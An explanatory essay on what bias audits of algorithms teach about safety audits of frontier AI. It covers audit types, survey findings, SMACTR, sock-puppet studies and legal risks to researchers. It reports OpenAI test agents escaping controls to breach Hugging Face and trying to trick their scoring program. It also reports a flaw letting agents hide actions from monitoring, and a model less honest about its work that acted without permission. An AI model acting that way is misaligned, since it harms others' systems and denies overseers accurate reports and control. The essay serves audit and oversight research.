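# What bias audits of algorithms teach about safety audits of frontier AI models

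## What a bias audit is and what a frontier safety audit is

An algorithmic audit is a structured check of a computer system, or of the organisation that runs it, against a stated claim, rule or standard, and it ends in a reported finding. Since the mid-2010s, researchers, journalists and companies have audited algorithms mostly for bias, checking whether a hiring tool, an advertising system or a face-analysis program treats some groups of people worse than others. Audits of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, began later. They test whether a model could help someone do great damage or could do it on its own. The two kinds of audit measure very different things, but auditors of both kinds have much the same disputes with the companies they examine.

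### Audits and what people confuse with them

An audit needs a standard or a claim to check against. Two computer scientists, Wilson and Mislove, audited pymetrics, a company that claimed its software screened job candidates fairly. They examined the company's code and tested the software on deliberately biased data, according to *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022).

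An evaluation needs no such standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for any activity that measures or characterises a model, a system or the organisation behind it. For example, OpenAI arranged outside tests of how long GPT-5 could work on its own and how well it could plan laboratory work and attack computer systems. Such a test becomes part of an audit when somebody compares its result with a standard, such as a developer's promise to add safeguards once a model passes a certain level of ability.

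Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its failures. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions one such exercise, in which Apollo, which studies deceptive models, stress-tested OpenAI's training to keep its models from scheming (working covertly against their developer's intentions). A red team that finds a failure has proved that it exists, but a team that finds nothing has proved much less, because a better team might have succeeded.

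An impact assessment is a forecast of whom a system could affect and how, and usually the organisation that builds or uses the system writes it. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2019, would have directed the Federal Trade Commission to require such assessments from companies that handle personal information. (Costanza-Chock and colleagues describe the same bill as one that would mandate audits, which gives some idea of how loosely people in the field use these words.)

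An incident investigation looks for the causes of something that has already gone wrong. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, carried out one with the nonprofit Redwood Research after OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

### First, second and third parties

Auditors also differ in their ties to the company they audit. In a first-party audit, the company's own staff do the work. Amazon's internal reviewers found that an experimental hiring algorithm discriminated against women, and news reports in 2018 revealed that Amazon had dropped it. In a second-party audit, a contractor does the work. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls these "audits-as-a-service" and counts the big four accounting firms among the sellers. A third-party auditor has no contract with the company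 and no duty to it. For example, the news organisation ProPublica analysed the scores that Northpointe sold to predict which criminal defendants would reoffend, and found that they wrongly flagged Black defendants as future offenders more often than white ones.

These definitions are harder to apply when the company invites the auditor in. Wilson and Mislove worked for pymetrics as contractors, so theirs was a second-party audit, but the company marketed it as a peer-reviewed "third-party audit". Many members of FAccT, the research conference where the study appeared, objected in an open letter that pymetrics had paid for the study and that several of its employees were coauthors.

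The same dispute has arisen over safety audits of frontier models. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI described METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as "independent third party labs". In a July 2026 update, OpenAI (2026) called the METR and Redwood investigation a "third-party assessment". All of these organisations had access only because OpenAI granted it.

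Brundage and colleagues go further and define a frontier audit as a third-party check that rests on deep access to non-public information. With a closed model, only the developer can grant that access, so the auditor must be invited. They note that developers typically grant access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. An audit that meets their definition will therefore usually not meet the one in *Who Audits the Auditors?*. There is a case for their criterion, freedom from conflicts of interest, because a nonprofit that takes no fee and signs a confidentiality agreement is in a different position from a consultant on a retainer. But an outsider can check whether a contract exists, while a conflict of interest is a matter of degree that both sides have reason to play down. Several of the Brundage paper's authors also work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, evaluators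 that gain from a broader use of "third-party". The narrower sense is therefore safer. "Evaluator" can refer to any outside organisation that tests frontier models or examines their developers' safety practices, whatever its contract calls it.

### Where bias audits came from, and what the field looked like by 2022

Bias audits of algorithms use a method that is older than the algorithms themselves. To find out whether landlords or employers discriminated, social scientists and civil-rights groups sent pairs of testers, alike in income and manner but different in race, to ask about the same flat or apply for the same job. They then counted how often one tester got an offer and the other was refused. Because the testers differed only in race, a consistent gap suggested that race was the reason. Researchers later applied the design to software, using invented user accounts or matched inputs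 instead of human testers.

Other bias audits start from a system's real decisions. If a hiring tool passes 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, auditors divide the women's selection rate by the men's to get an impact ratio of 0.6.

In the early 2020s, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed the field of AI auditing for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. They listed 438 people and 189 organisations involved in AI auditing, interviewed ten leaders in the field, and collected 152 survey responses, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an audit.

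Only 7% of the auditors said they used a standardised framework and set of tools. The head of internal audit at a social media company told the interviewers that there were "literally no standards". Three quarters of respondents said audits were barely regulated or not regulated at all, and 1% thought the regulation sufficient. Of the respondents, 47% wanted the law to define what an audit involves, while 53% wanted it only to set standards and guidelines. Cathy O'Neil, who runs the auditing firm ORCAA, feared that a legal definition would be too narrow, but Liz O'Sullivan, who ran another firm, Parity, worried that dishonest companies would rush in to sell audits if the law didn't define them.

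Auditors supported disclosure more often than they practiced it. Some 82% agreed that audit results should be public at least in part, but when the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their process, only seven supplied any documentation and four supplied results. Several blamed confidentiality agreements with clients. O'Neil said that clients would not hire her if she demanded disclosure. Half of the third-party auditors, who have no client to ask, said they always disclosed. The auditors whom respondents named as the best in the field had all published at least one audit, so publishing does not seem to have hurt their reputations.

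Follow-up was also weak. Of the auditors, 65% had no commitment from the audited company to fix what they found within a set time, and 80% had recommended changes that the company never made.

These figures call for some caution because only 12 first-party, 16 second-party and 11 third-party auditors answered, most respondents came from the United States, and the answers are self-reports. The survey also can't show whether weak audits result from the client's power over the auditor or from the lack of any agreed standard to audit against, since both were present nearly everywhere.

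### What frontier safety audits look for, and who does them

Frontier auditors mostly worry about four things: weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and deception. The worry about weapons is that a model could give real help to somebody trying to make a biological or chemical weapon. Loss of control covers models that act for long stretches outside human direction or resist correction. Deception covers models that hide what they can do or what they are trying to do, and it is the hardest of the four to test for. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI, announced in November 2026, is an example of such a test. Six people will spend four months studying whether training rewards a model for subverting its controls, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI's own staff use the models, and whether someone reading the model's reasoning would notice it.

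Brundage and colleagues want a wider scope that includes the theft of models and user data, as well as social harms such as addiction to AI. They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because a model can do harm even if it is never sold.

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding problems that developers then fixed. A small group of nonprofits and firms do the rest of the work. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Some of these are embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the developer with some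 of the access an employee has.

Much of this work is evaluation in the sense above, and produces a measurement or a list of weaknesses without judging whether a standard was met. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) comes closer to an audit of organisations. Several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR then wrote a public report that included only the non-public facts the developers had approved.

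### The Hugging Face breach

An incident in July 2026 made outside scrutiny urgent. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with reduced safeguards, behind controls meant to keep them off the internet. The models got around the controls and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the breach mainly to a research model that the company had never released. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, counts about 1,200 agents (copies of the models working on their own) between July 7 and 13, and reports that they spent days trying to trick the program that scored the test. Hugging Face caught the intrusion with AI-assisted monitoring, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and disclosed it on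 July 16 without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that California's law on frontier models did not require OpenAI to report the breach, because the law's definition of a "critical safety incident" is too narrow to cover it. Outsiders could not have found the danger by testing OpenAI's products, because the main model was not among them.

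### Two arguments about what carries over

One argument that frontier auditors can learn a good deal from a decade of bias audits concerns institutions.

1. Bias audits often failed to inform the public or to change the system, and the main reason was the company's hold over the auditor: it chose and paid the auditor, controlled access, and could keep the findings private.
2. Frontier developers have the same hold over their evaluators.
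3. Where a company has this hold, audits fail in the same ways, whatever the auditor is looking for.
4. So the institutional lessons of bias audits, about who appoints auditors and who controls access and publication, carry over to frontier models.

*Outsider Oversight* (2022) supports the third premise with precedents from audits outside the field of algorithms, where auditors were compromised because the company they audited had selected, paid or employed them.

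The obvious objection to the second premise is that frontier developers, unlike vendors of hiring tools, have a reason to want a thorough audit because they can be harmed by their own product's failures. A developer whose model escapes its controls is among the first victims, as OpenAI was in July. A vendor whose hiring tool unfairly rejects women does not suffer the harm itself and may even be better off not knowing about it. O'Sullivan told the field scan's interviewers that company lawyers tend to feel safer not knowing how much their models discriminate.

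I think this is right about searching and much weaker about publishing.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that, according to two people familiar with the talks, as late as October 5, 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with decide for themselves what to publish. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over whole reports. Even by the companies' own account, the developer keeps some say over what the public reads. A company can want accurate findings for its own use and still prefer that its customers and regulators not see all of them.

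The other argument concerns measurement, and its conclusion is more pessimistic.

1. Bias audits measure differences between groups that show up often and that anybody with the system's outputs can see.
2. Dangerous capabilities and deceptive tendencies show up rarely, can stay latent until somebody works to bring them out, and may be under active concealment by the model or its developer.
3. A method that counts frequent, visible outcomes cannot establish that something rare, latent or concealed is absent.
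4. So the measurement methods of bias audits do not carry over unchanged.

Some arithmetic shows why the third premise matters. In the hiring example above, with 100 men and 100 women, the gap of 20 percentage points is about three times its standard error, so 200 records are enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, an auditor who samples 1,000 has a 99% chance of seeing nothing, and needs about 300,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. These figures assume the model behaves the same way under test as in use. If it detects the test and avoids the dangerous behaviour, a larger sample of the same kind doesn't help.

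Goyal and colleagues offer some experimental support. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the target model it could see. The number of queries and the auditor's size mattered more than access to the target's internals for estimating a fairness gap. But access to the internals was decisive for catching a developer who passes off a model's response to one input as its response to another. The targets were small classifiers that the researchers had built, so the results are better evidence for the direction of this difference than for its size in frontier models.

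One could object that the first premise makes bias audits sound easier than they are. Bias auditors also meet rare cases. Alex Vaughan, the chief science officer of pymetrics, told the field scan's interviewers that "sample size issues are very real" for very small groups, such as transgender and intersex candidates. Bias auditors also face concealment, and the faked responses in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues model a company that makes an unfair system look fair. Frontier auditors should therefore want to know any methods bias auditors have for handling small samples and dishonest companies. But an auditor can often deal with a small group by collecting more records or creating matched test cases because a hiring tool does not try to work out who is querying it, whereas a frontier model might.

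## Audits carried out inside the company

A company can audit its own system before anyone outside knows the system exists. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) set out a method for this in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google, including Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its Ethical AI team. Raji and her colleagues criticized outside audits because the auditors usually came in after a system had harmed people and could see only the model's outputs. They proposed a first-party audit that runs alongside development and checks the product against the company's own declared principles.

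### Five stages and a photo booth

The method is called SMACTR, after its stages: scoping, mapping, artifact (document) collection, testing and reflection. Raji and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary consultancy, Company X, whose principles cover transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy. One client, Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., wants photo booths that take the picture when the customer smiles. The researchers chose this example because it looks harmless. The other client wants a tool that screens for child abuse, where a mistake could break up a family or leave a child in danger.

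In the scoping stage, the auditors identify what the product is for and whom it could hurt, but barely examine the system. The product team gives them its requirements document and a statement of the principles it means to follow. The auditors then write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment. For the booth, they expect no harm much worse than annoying or excluding customers.

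During mapping, the auditors interview the engineers, review the product's history and list everyone involved, so that others can later trace who contributed what. They also start a failure modes and effects analysis, a technique from safety engineering in which people list the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each. A smile detector, for example, could fail autistic customers, people from cultures where one doesn't smile in formal photographs, and anyone who wants a different sort of picture.

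Next the auditors go through a checklist of the documents that the product team should already have. Two matter most. A model card describes how a model was built, what it is for and how well it works for different groups, while a datasheet describes where the data came from and whom it covers. The booth's model card warns that somebody might mistake a smile for happiness. Its datasheet covers CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs behind the detector, in which 78% of the faces are 45 or younger and 86% belong to one skin-tone group. (Raji and colleagues call that group darker-skinned. They have probably swapped the labels, since most of the celebrities in CelebA are light-skinned.)

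In the testing stage, the auditors try to make the detector fail, using inputs they choose from the list of failures. They then rank each failure by combining its likelihood, based on how often it occurred in testing, with its severity, based on the impact assessment and the interviews. In the main text, Raji and colleagues explain this rule but don't give a finished ranking for the booth. The table below applies the rule to failures they mention, but the grades are only illustrative.

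| Failure | Likelihood | Severity | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector works worse for groups that are rare in the training photographs | High | Mid | High |
| The booth ignores customers who don't smile in the expected way | Mid | Mid | Mid |
| The company stores customers' faces without proper consent | Low | High | Mid |
| Somebody treats a smile as a measure of mood | Low | Mid | Low |

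Safety engineers usually also grade how hard a failure is to detect. They score severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three scores. A failure that scores 10, 2 and 9 therefore ranks higher than one that scores 6, 7 and 2, by 180 to 84. If the auditors leave detection out, as Raji and colleagues do, the second failure ranks higher, by 42 to 20. The omission hardly matters for a photo booth, because customers notice when it doesn't work, but it matters a great deal for a frontier model, where a dangerous tendency could get a low likelihood score simply because the tests were bad at finding it.

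In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the company's principles and agree with the engineers on a plan for repairs. Happy-Go-Lucky could retrain the detector on more varied faces, leave the smile trigger off until the customer turns it on, and tell customers how it stores their pictures. Company X could then approve the booth, but it might well stall or cancel the child-abuse tool. All the paperwork goes into a design history file, which the auditors use to write their final report.

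Raji and colleagues say who writes most of these documents, but not who signs any of them. They write that leadership "can" review the plan of repairs and that the audit "can inform" a decision to abandon the product, but they don't say who makes that decision or what happens if leadership wants to release a product that the auditors want to stop.

### What frontier developers produce

Frontier developers publish several kinds of document that do parts of the same job. The closest to scoping is a safety framework, in which a developer says which dangers it will test for and what safeguards it will require if it finds them. Anthropic published the first, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have followed.

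Which dangers a developer audits for depends partly on what it can measure. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves the company's full set of tests and safeguards for dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI self-improvement qualified, while sandbagging (a model's deliberate underperformance) and undermining safeguards went on a list for further research. This makes some sense, since a company can't enforce a limit it can't measure. But it means the audit best covers the dangers people already know how to test for, whereas Raji and colleagues start by asking who could be hurt.

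System cards cover much of artifact collection and testing. A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model to describe the model's tests and safeguards. It developed from the model card, which Mitchell, Gebru and Raji helped to invent. The testing sections are often long, but developers usually give only a few general paragraphs to the training data, which a datasheet would cover.

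Anthropic also writes risk reports, which resemble the final report in SMACTR. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July sets rules for their timing, contents, redactions and outside review. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that elects some of the company's directors, has been able to request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. SMACTR has nothing like this, though the power to request a review is weaker than the power to stop a release.

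Safety cases are the newest of these documents at frontier developers, though aviation and nuclear power have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines one as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) adds that the argument must be defensible. An auditor who ranks possible failures can finish by reporting that the tests found none of them. In a safety case, the developer must also argue that the tests would have found the failure if it were there. This step is missing from the photo booth ranking.

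On September 29, 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and a grader rewards its successes. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, they cover how developers train a model to behave, contain it and monitor it. Under the guidelines, automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, since a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to hide the rest. Developers should track whether models recognise tests, and decide how much recognition should block a training run. They should also store records of what AI agents do where nobody can edit them. SMACTR's design history file guards against forgetful or careless colleagues, but OpenAI also has to guard against the model tampering with the records.

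OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said that the guidelines didn't cover using models inside the company or releasing them. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had already introduced. It said that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before release.

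### Who could stop a release

Of the five stages, mapping has the weakest counterpart. Developers publish a lot about their models but rarely disclose which employees approved a particular model, which objected, and which could have refused.

OpenAI's September guidelines come closest to such a record. The blogger thezvi, who follows AI closely, summarises them in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. They provide for written dissents before a run and for approval by the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist. The dissents are pre-mortems, in which staff imagine that the project has failed and explain why. The blogger would like the board and ordinary technical staff to have a say too, so that the people who can refuse a run are not all at one level of management.

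The November description is vaguer. OpenAI says that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff, and "overseen" by a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The word "may" leaves open whether anybody outside the project has to review them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has sections on accepting risk and allocating responsibility, but a list of who is responsible for decisions doesn't record what they decided about a given model. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has also built a central control that can cut off the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This is useful in an emergency if somebody has the authority to give the order and is willing to do so.

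The people in these jobs also change often. Between July 2024 and April 2025, two heads of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which handled catastrophic risks, left the post without a public announcement from the company, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. OpenAI then put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders serve one-year terms, which a spokesperson said balanced continuity with fresh perspectives. In July 2026 the company merged safety and research under a vice president who reports to the Chief Research Officer, if *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a post on the commentary blog aidatumpoint, is right. Professional standards for internal auditors in other industries instead have the head of internal audit answer to the board, so that an executive can't easily bury a finding about his own department.

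### The departures from Google

What happened to Gebru and Mitchell is the obvious argument against relying on employees to audit their own company. In 2020, the year the framework appeared, they and several others wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including bias and energy use. Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees from it. She set conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper, and said she would agree on a date to leave if it refused. In December, Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says she hadn't resigned and that Google fired her.

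Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored relevant work and that its authors had given reviewers one day before the deadline instead of the two weeks they needed. Members of Gebru's team replied that Google often approved papers at short notice.

Google fired Mitchell in February 2021. The company said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. Press reports at the time said she had used a script to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity at Google and about Gebru's dismissal.

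The original dispute was over a research paper, so it doesn't prove that Google overruled the audit of a product. Mitchell's case is also hard to judge from outside, because a company may have good reason to punish an employee who takes private data. But even by Google's account, its managers decided whether two of its experts could publish a criticism of a technology the company was building into its products, and the managers wouldn't say whom they had consulted.

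Raji and colleagues knew that internal auditors share an interest with the company they audit, and warned that audits could turn into "acts of reputation management". They advised auditors to be mindful of their own biases and their organisation's. That advice may help an auditor who unconsciously favours her employer, but neither it nor any of the five stages protects one who loses her job for reaching an unwelcome conclusion. Some frontier developers have tried to fill this gap. For example, in the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised staff a way to report breaches of the policy anonymously. In a small team, though, a manager can often guess who sent the report.

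### Access and timing

Defenders of internal audit often say that it gives up independence in exchange for access and timing. They are right about timing, and 2026 provided better examples of this than Raji and colleagues had.

In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model trained to work on long tasks, which a limited number of employees had been using. The model failed in ways the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, began monitoring the model's whole course of action, and only then restored limited access. In August, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

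In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal*, in an interview that thezvi quotes, that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also more often went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools that might be unsafe. The public had no access to the model when OpenAI stepped in, which was also true of the main model in the Hugging Face breach. A court or regulator would probably have heard about the problem only after the release.

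This is a strong case for internal audits but weaker evidence that they work when stopping is expensive. The accounts of what the tests found come from OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra had been out less than a month, so the company still had a new flagship to sell, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business. The August pause probably cost more, but it came after a breach that had already publicly embarrassed the company. A better test would be a case where the head of safety opposes releasing a model that the developer badly needs to release, with no scandal in the news.

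In 2020 Raji and colleagues said that outside auditors saw only a model's outputs. That is still true for most commercial systems, but a frontier developer can give outsiders more access. In 2026 OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, the nonprofits that investigated the Hugging Face breach, carry out a pilot review of its internal systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI's own staff had missed these weaknesses, although they already had access to the systems. The company told the two groups that it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs.

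## Audits from outside with test accounts

OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine its internal systems. Most people who audited algorithms from outside in the 2010s had no such access and had to work from what customers could see. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes five audit designs, four of which need no help from the company.

Sandvig and colleagues began with the example of SABRE, a reservation system that American Airlines ran and travel agents used to book flights on many airlines. American's staff adjusted the search results to favour its own flights, and travel agents and rival airlines noticed. The company's president told Congress that American had built the system to gain this advantage, and in 1984 regulators ordered reservation systems to disclose how they ranked flights. Sandvig and colleagues thought that internet companies were unlikely to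 disclose their algorithms unless forced to, so outsiders would need other ways to find out what the algorithms did.

### Five designs

In a code audit, the auditor reads the program. Companies treat their code as a trade secret, and publishing it can help spammers, so even Reddit, which published most of its code, kept part of its voting system secret. Even with the code, an auditor may not be able to tell whether a program discriminates. Discrimination usually comes from the combination of a program and its data, not from a line telling the computer to reject applicants who aren't white. Expert programmers disagreed in public about what Reddit's published ranking code did, and they had to run data through it to find out. Reading the "code" of a frontier model would be even harder, since most of it consists of billions of numbers that nobody wrote.

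In a non-invasive user audit, the auditor asks ordinary users what a platform showed them or to share their records. This captures what happens to real people without disturbing the platform. But the auditor doesn't assign users to groups at random, so if poorer users get worse search results, the cause could be their income, their location or the words they typed. People also misremember what they did online, and many won't share searches about their health or their debts.

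In a scraping audit, a script sends the platform a long series of requests and records the responses. A journalist at *The Atlantic* did this to Netflix and found 76,897 categories of film, including "Critically-acclaimed Emotional Underdog Movies". Scraping is good for mapping what a system contains but poor at showing how the system treats different people, because the script doesn't simulate different users.

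A sock-puppet audit works like the old housing test, but with invented users in place of human testers, so it can show that a trait caused a difference in treatment. Invented users can also have traits that real people prefer not to discuss, such as HIV or poverty. But the auditor gives the platform false information, which usually breaches its terms of service.

A collaborative audit replaces the scripts with paid or volunteer testers who follow the auditor's instructions. Sandvig and colleagues found this design the most promising, largely because they believed that US law could prohibit using a program to act like a user but allow paying a person to do the same tasks. They thought this distinction absurd. However, paying so many people costs more than running a script, and testers who pose as somebody else still deceive the platform.

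Sandvig and colleagues also pointed out that economists in the 1970s tested many landlords to estimate how common housing discrimination was, and no single landlord mattered much. An audit of Google's search engine, by contrast, examines one company, which has lawyers and a reason to resist.

### A thousand simulated job seekers

Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, used the sock-puppet design to test whether Google showed men and women different advertisements. Instead of registered accounts, their program, AdFisher, used 1,000 browsers with no history, opened in blocks of ten because their equipment could run only ten at a time. In each block, it set the gender to female for five randomly chosen browsers and male for the other five on Google's Ad Settings page, where users could see and edit the profile Google kept on them. All ten then visited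 100 popular employment websites, to look like job seekers, and collected the text ads Google placed on the *Times of India* site. They ran on the same machine at the same time, so neither location nor time of day could explain a difference between the groups.

The experiment ran in May 2014 and collected 43,393 ads. Datta and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that predicted a browser's gender from the ads it had received, rather than deciding in advance which ads to compare. They trained it on the ads from 900 browsers and tested it on the remaining 100. The classifier was right 93% of the time, compared with about half the time for random guessing.

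To check that this wasn't luck, the team used a permutation test. If Google had ignored gender, the labels "male" and "female" would be arbitrary, and the classifier should do about as well with any other way of dividing each block into five and five. There are 252 ways to divide one block and roughly 10^24 ways to divide the ten test blocks, too many to try, so AdFisher shuffled the labels within blocks a million times and counted how often the classifier did at least as well as with the real labels. The team reported a cautious upper estimate of the p-value (the probability of doing this well by chance) of 0.0000053, which is what the method gives when none of the million shuffles does as well. Because they had run five experiments on gender, they multiplied this by five, and the result was still far below the usual cutoff of 0.05.

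Then they looked at which ads had revealed the browsers' gender. The two strongest signs of a male browser were ads from one career-coaching service for jobs paying over $200,000. Google showed them 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group.

This was the only one of the five gender experiments with a significant result. When Datta and colleagues repeated it in July, the two ads had fallen from 2,170 appearances to 48. All 48 went to men, which fits the earlier pattern, but they were too few to be statistically significant. The first result is still strong evidence that gender affected the ads in May, but we can learn little from it about how often Google's ads discriminated in general, or even whether the same ads would have done so a few months later.

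The researchers also could not say who was responsible. The coaching service might have asked Google to favour men, or it might have targeted a trait correlated with being male. Google's software might also have learned that men clicked on the ads more often, without anyone at either company intending the result. Datta and colleagues would have blamed different people in each case, but they could not tell the cases apart from outside. Google and the advertiser each had enough information to investigate the other.

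In another experiment, they sent 500 browsers to websites about substance abuse and left 500 others idle. The first group then received 3,309 ads for one rehabilitation centre, about 16% of all the ads that group received, and the idle group received none. Yet Google's Ad Settings page listed no interests for any of the browsers. The centre had probably paid for ads aimed at people who had visited its site. But whoever was responsible for the ads, the page meant to tell users about their profiles left out something that affected what they saw. Outside auditors can draw firmer conclusions when they check a company's own statement, because it is clear who made it.

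Auditors can't prove with this method that an effect is absent, however many browsers they use. Datta and colleagues acknowledged that they might miss discrimination because they had simulated the wrong users or collected too few ads. A company could fairly say that their May experiment found a problem, but not that their July experiment ruled one out.

### Prosecution, lawsuits and closed accounts

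In 2014 Sandvig and colleagues doubted that sock-puppet audits would be workable, mainly because of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US law against hacking. The law makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer "without authorization", and prosecutors could argue that anyone who broke a website's terms lacked authorization. In 2016 Sandvig and several others sued the government over the law, including Wilson and Mislove, the computer scientists who audited pymetrics. Wilson and Mislove wanted to post invented job seekers and jobs on hiring sites, with a notice that they weren't real, and see whether race or gender affected how the sites ranked the candidates.

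In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a judge on the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that breaking a consumer website's terms of service isn't by itself a crime under the Act. A user commits the crime by getting past a real barrier, such as a password that only certain people are entitled to use. The judge reasoned that few people read the terms, that companies can change them at will, and that enforcing them as criminal law would let every website define its own crimes. Wilson and Mislove planned to use passwords from accounts they had created themselves, so their research was legal under the Act.

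This removed much of the threat of prosecution but left other risks. The judge noted that breaking a site's terms might still have consequences in civil law, and didn't decide whether a company could withdraw permission by sending the researcher a letter. The law firm ZwillGen (2020) adds that the ruling doesn't bind courts outside the District of Columbia. In 2021 the Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly, in *Van Buren v. United States*, but didn't decide whether a company's written policies can define what counts as authorized access.

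A platform can also stop an audit without going to court. The Ad Observatory, a project at New York University, asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political ads they saw on Facebook. This was a user audit in the terms of Sandvig and colleagues, except that it relied on software instead of users' memories, and it involved no fake accounts. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' personal accounts and cut off their access to its data, according to Bloomberg News' *Facebook Disables Accounts Tied to NYU Research Project* (2021).

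Facebook said it was protecting its users' privacy. In *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*, Clark (2021) wrote for the company that the extension collected names and links to profiles, including data about people who had never installed it. He said that Facebook had warned the researchers before they launched the extension in 2020 and had later offered them a fuller dataset on election ads, which they declined. He also linked the decision to a privacy order the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had imposed on Facebook.

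Two days later, the FTC's acting head of consumer protection objected in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg. He called the suggestion that the order had required this "inaccurate" and noted that Facebook had since admitted as much (Levine, 2021, *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*). He added that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest (Fortune, 2021). Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had reviewed the extension's privacy and also called Facebook's justification wrong (Vincent, 2021, *Facebook’s ban of third-party researchers ‘deeply concerning’*).

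Facebook's complaint about people who hadn't consented is reasonable, and an auditor should try to collect as little data about bystanders as possible. But its offer of other data was a poor substitute, because an auditor can't check whether a company left anything out by using data the company selected. Facebook could close the accounts even if it was wrong about everything else.

### Safe harbours for AI research

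AI developers have even more control over outsiders than Facebook had. Anybody who wants to study a closed model needs an account with the developer or with a company that resells access, and the model's answers, unlike most social media posts, aren't public. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney did so most often. It repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator could reproduce copyrighted pictures. Lost subscriptions and replacement accounts in such cases can cost hundreds of dollars. Testers have also faced legal threats. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

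Longpre and coauthors drew partly on their own and their colleagues' experience, so they can't say how common suspensions were. They admit that their sample leaves out people who were too worried to start. Those who went ahead had reason to pick safer subjects, such as attacks that make a model say something rude, over ones that might reveal a serious danger.

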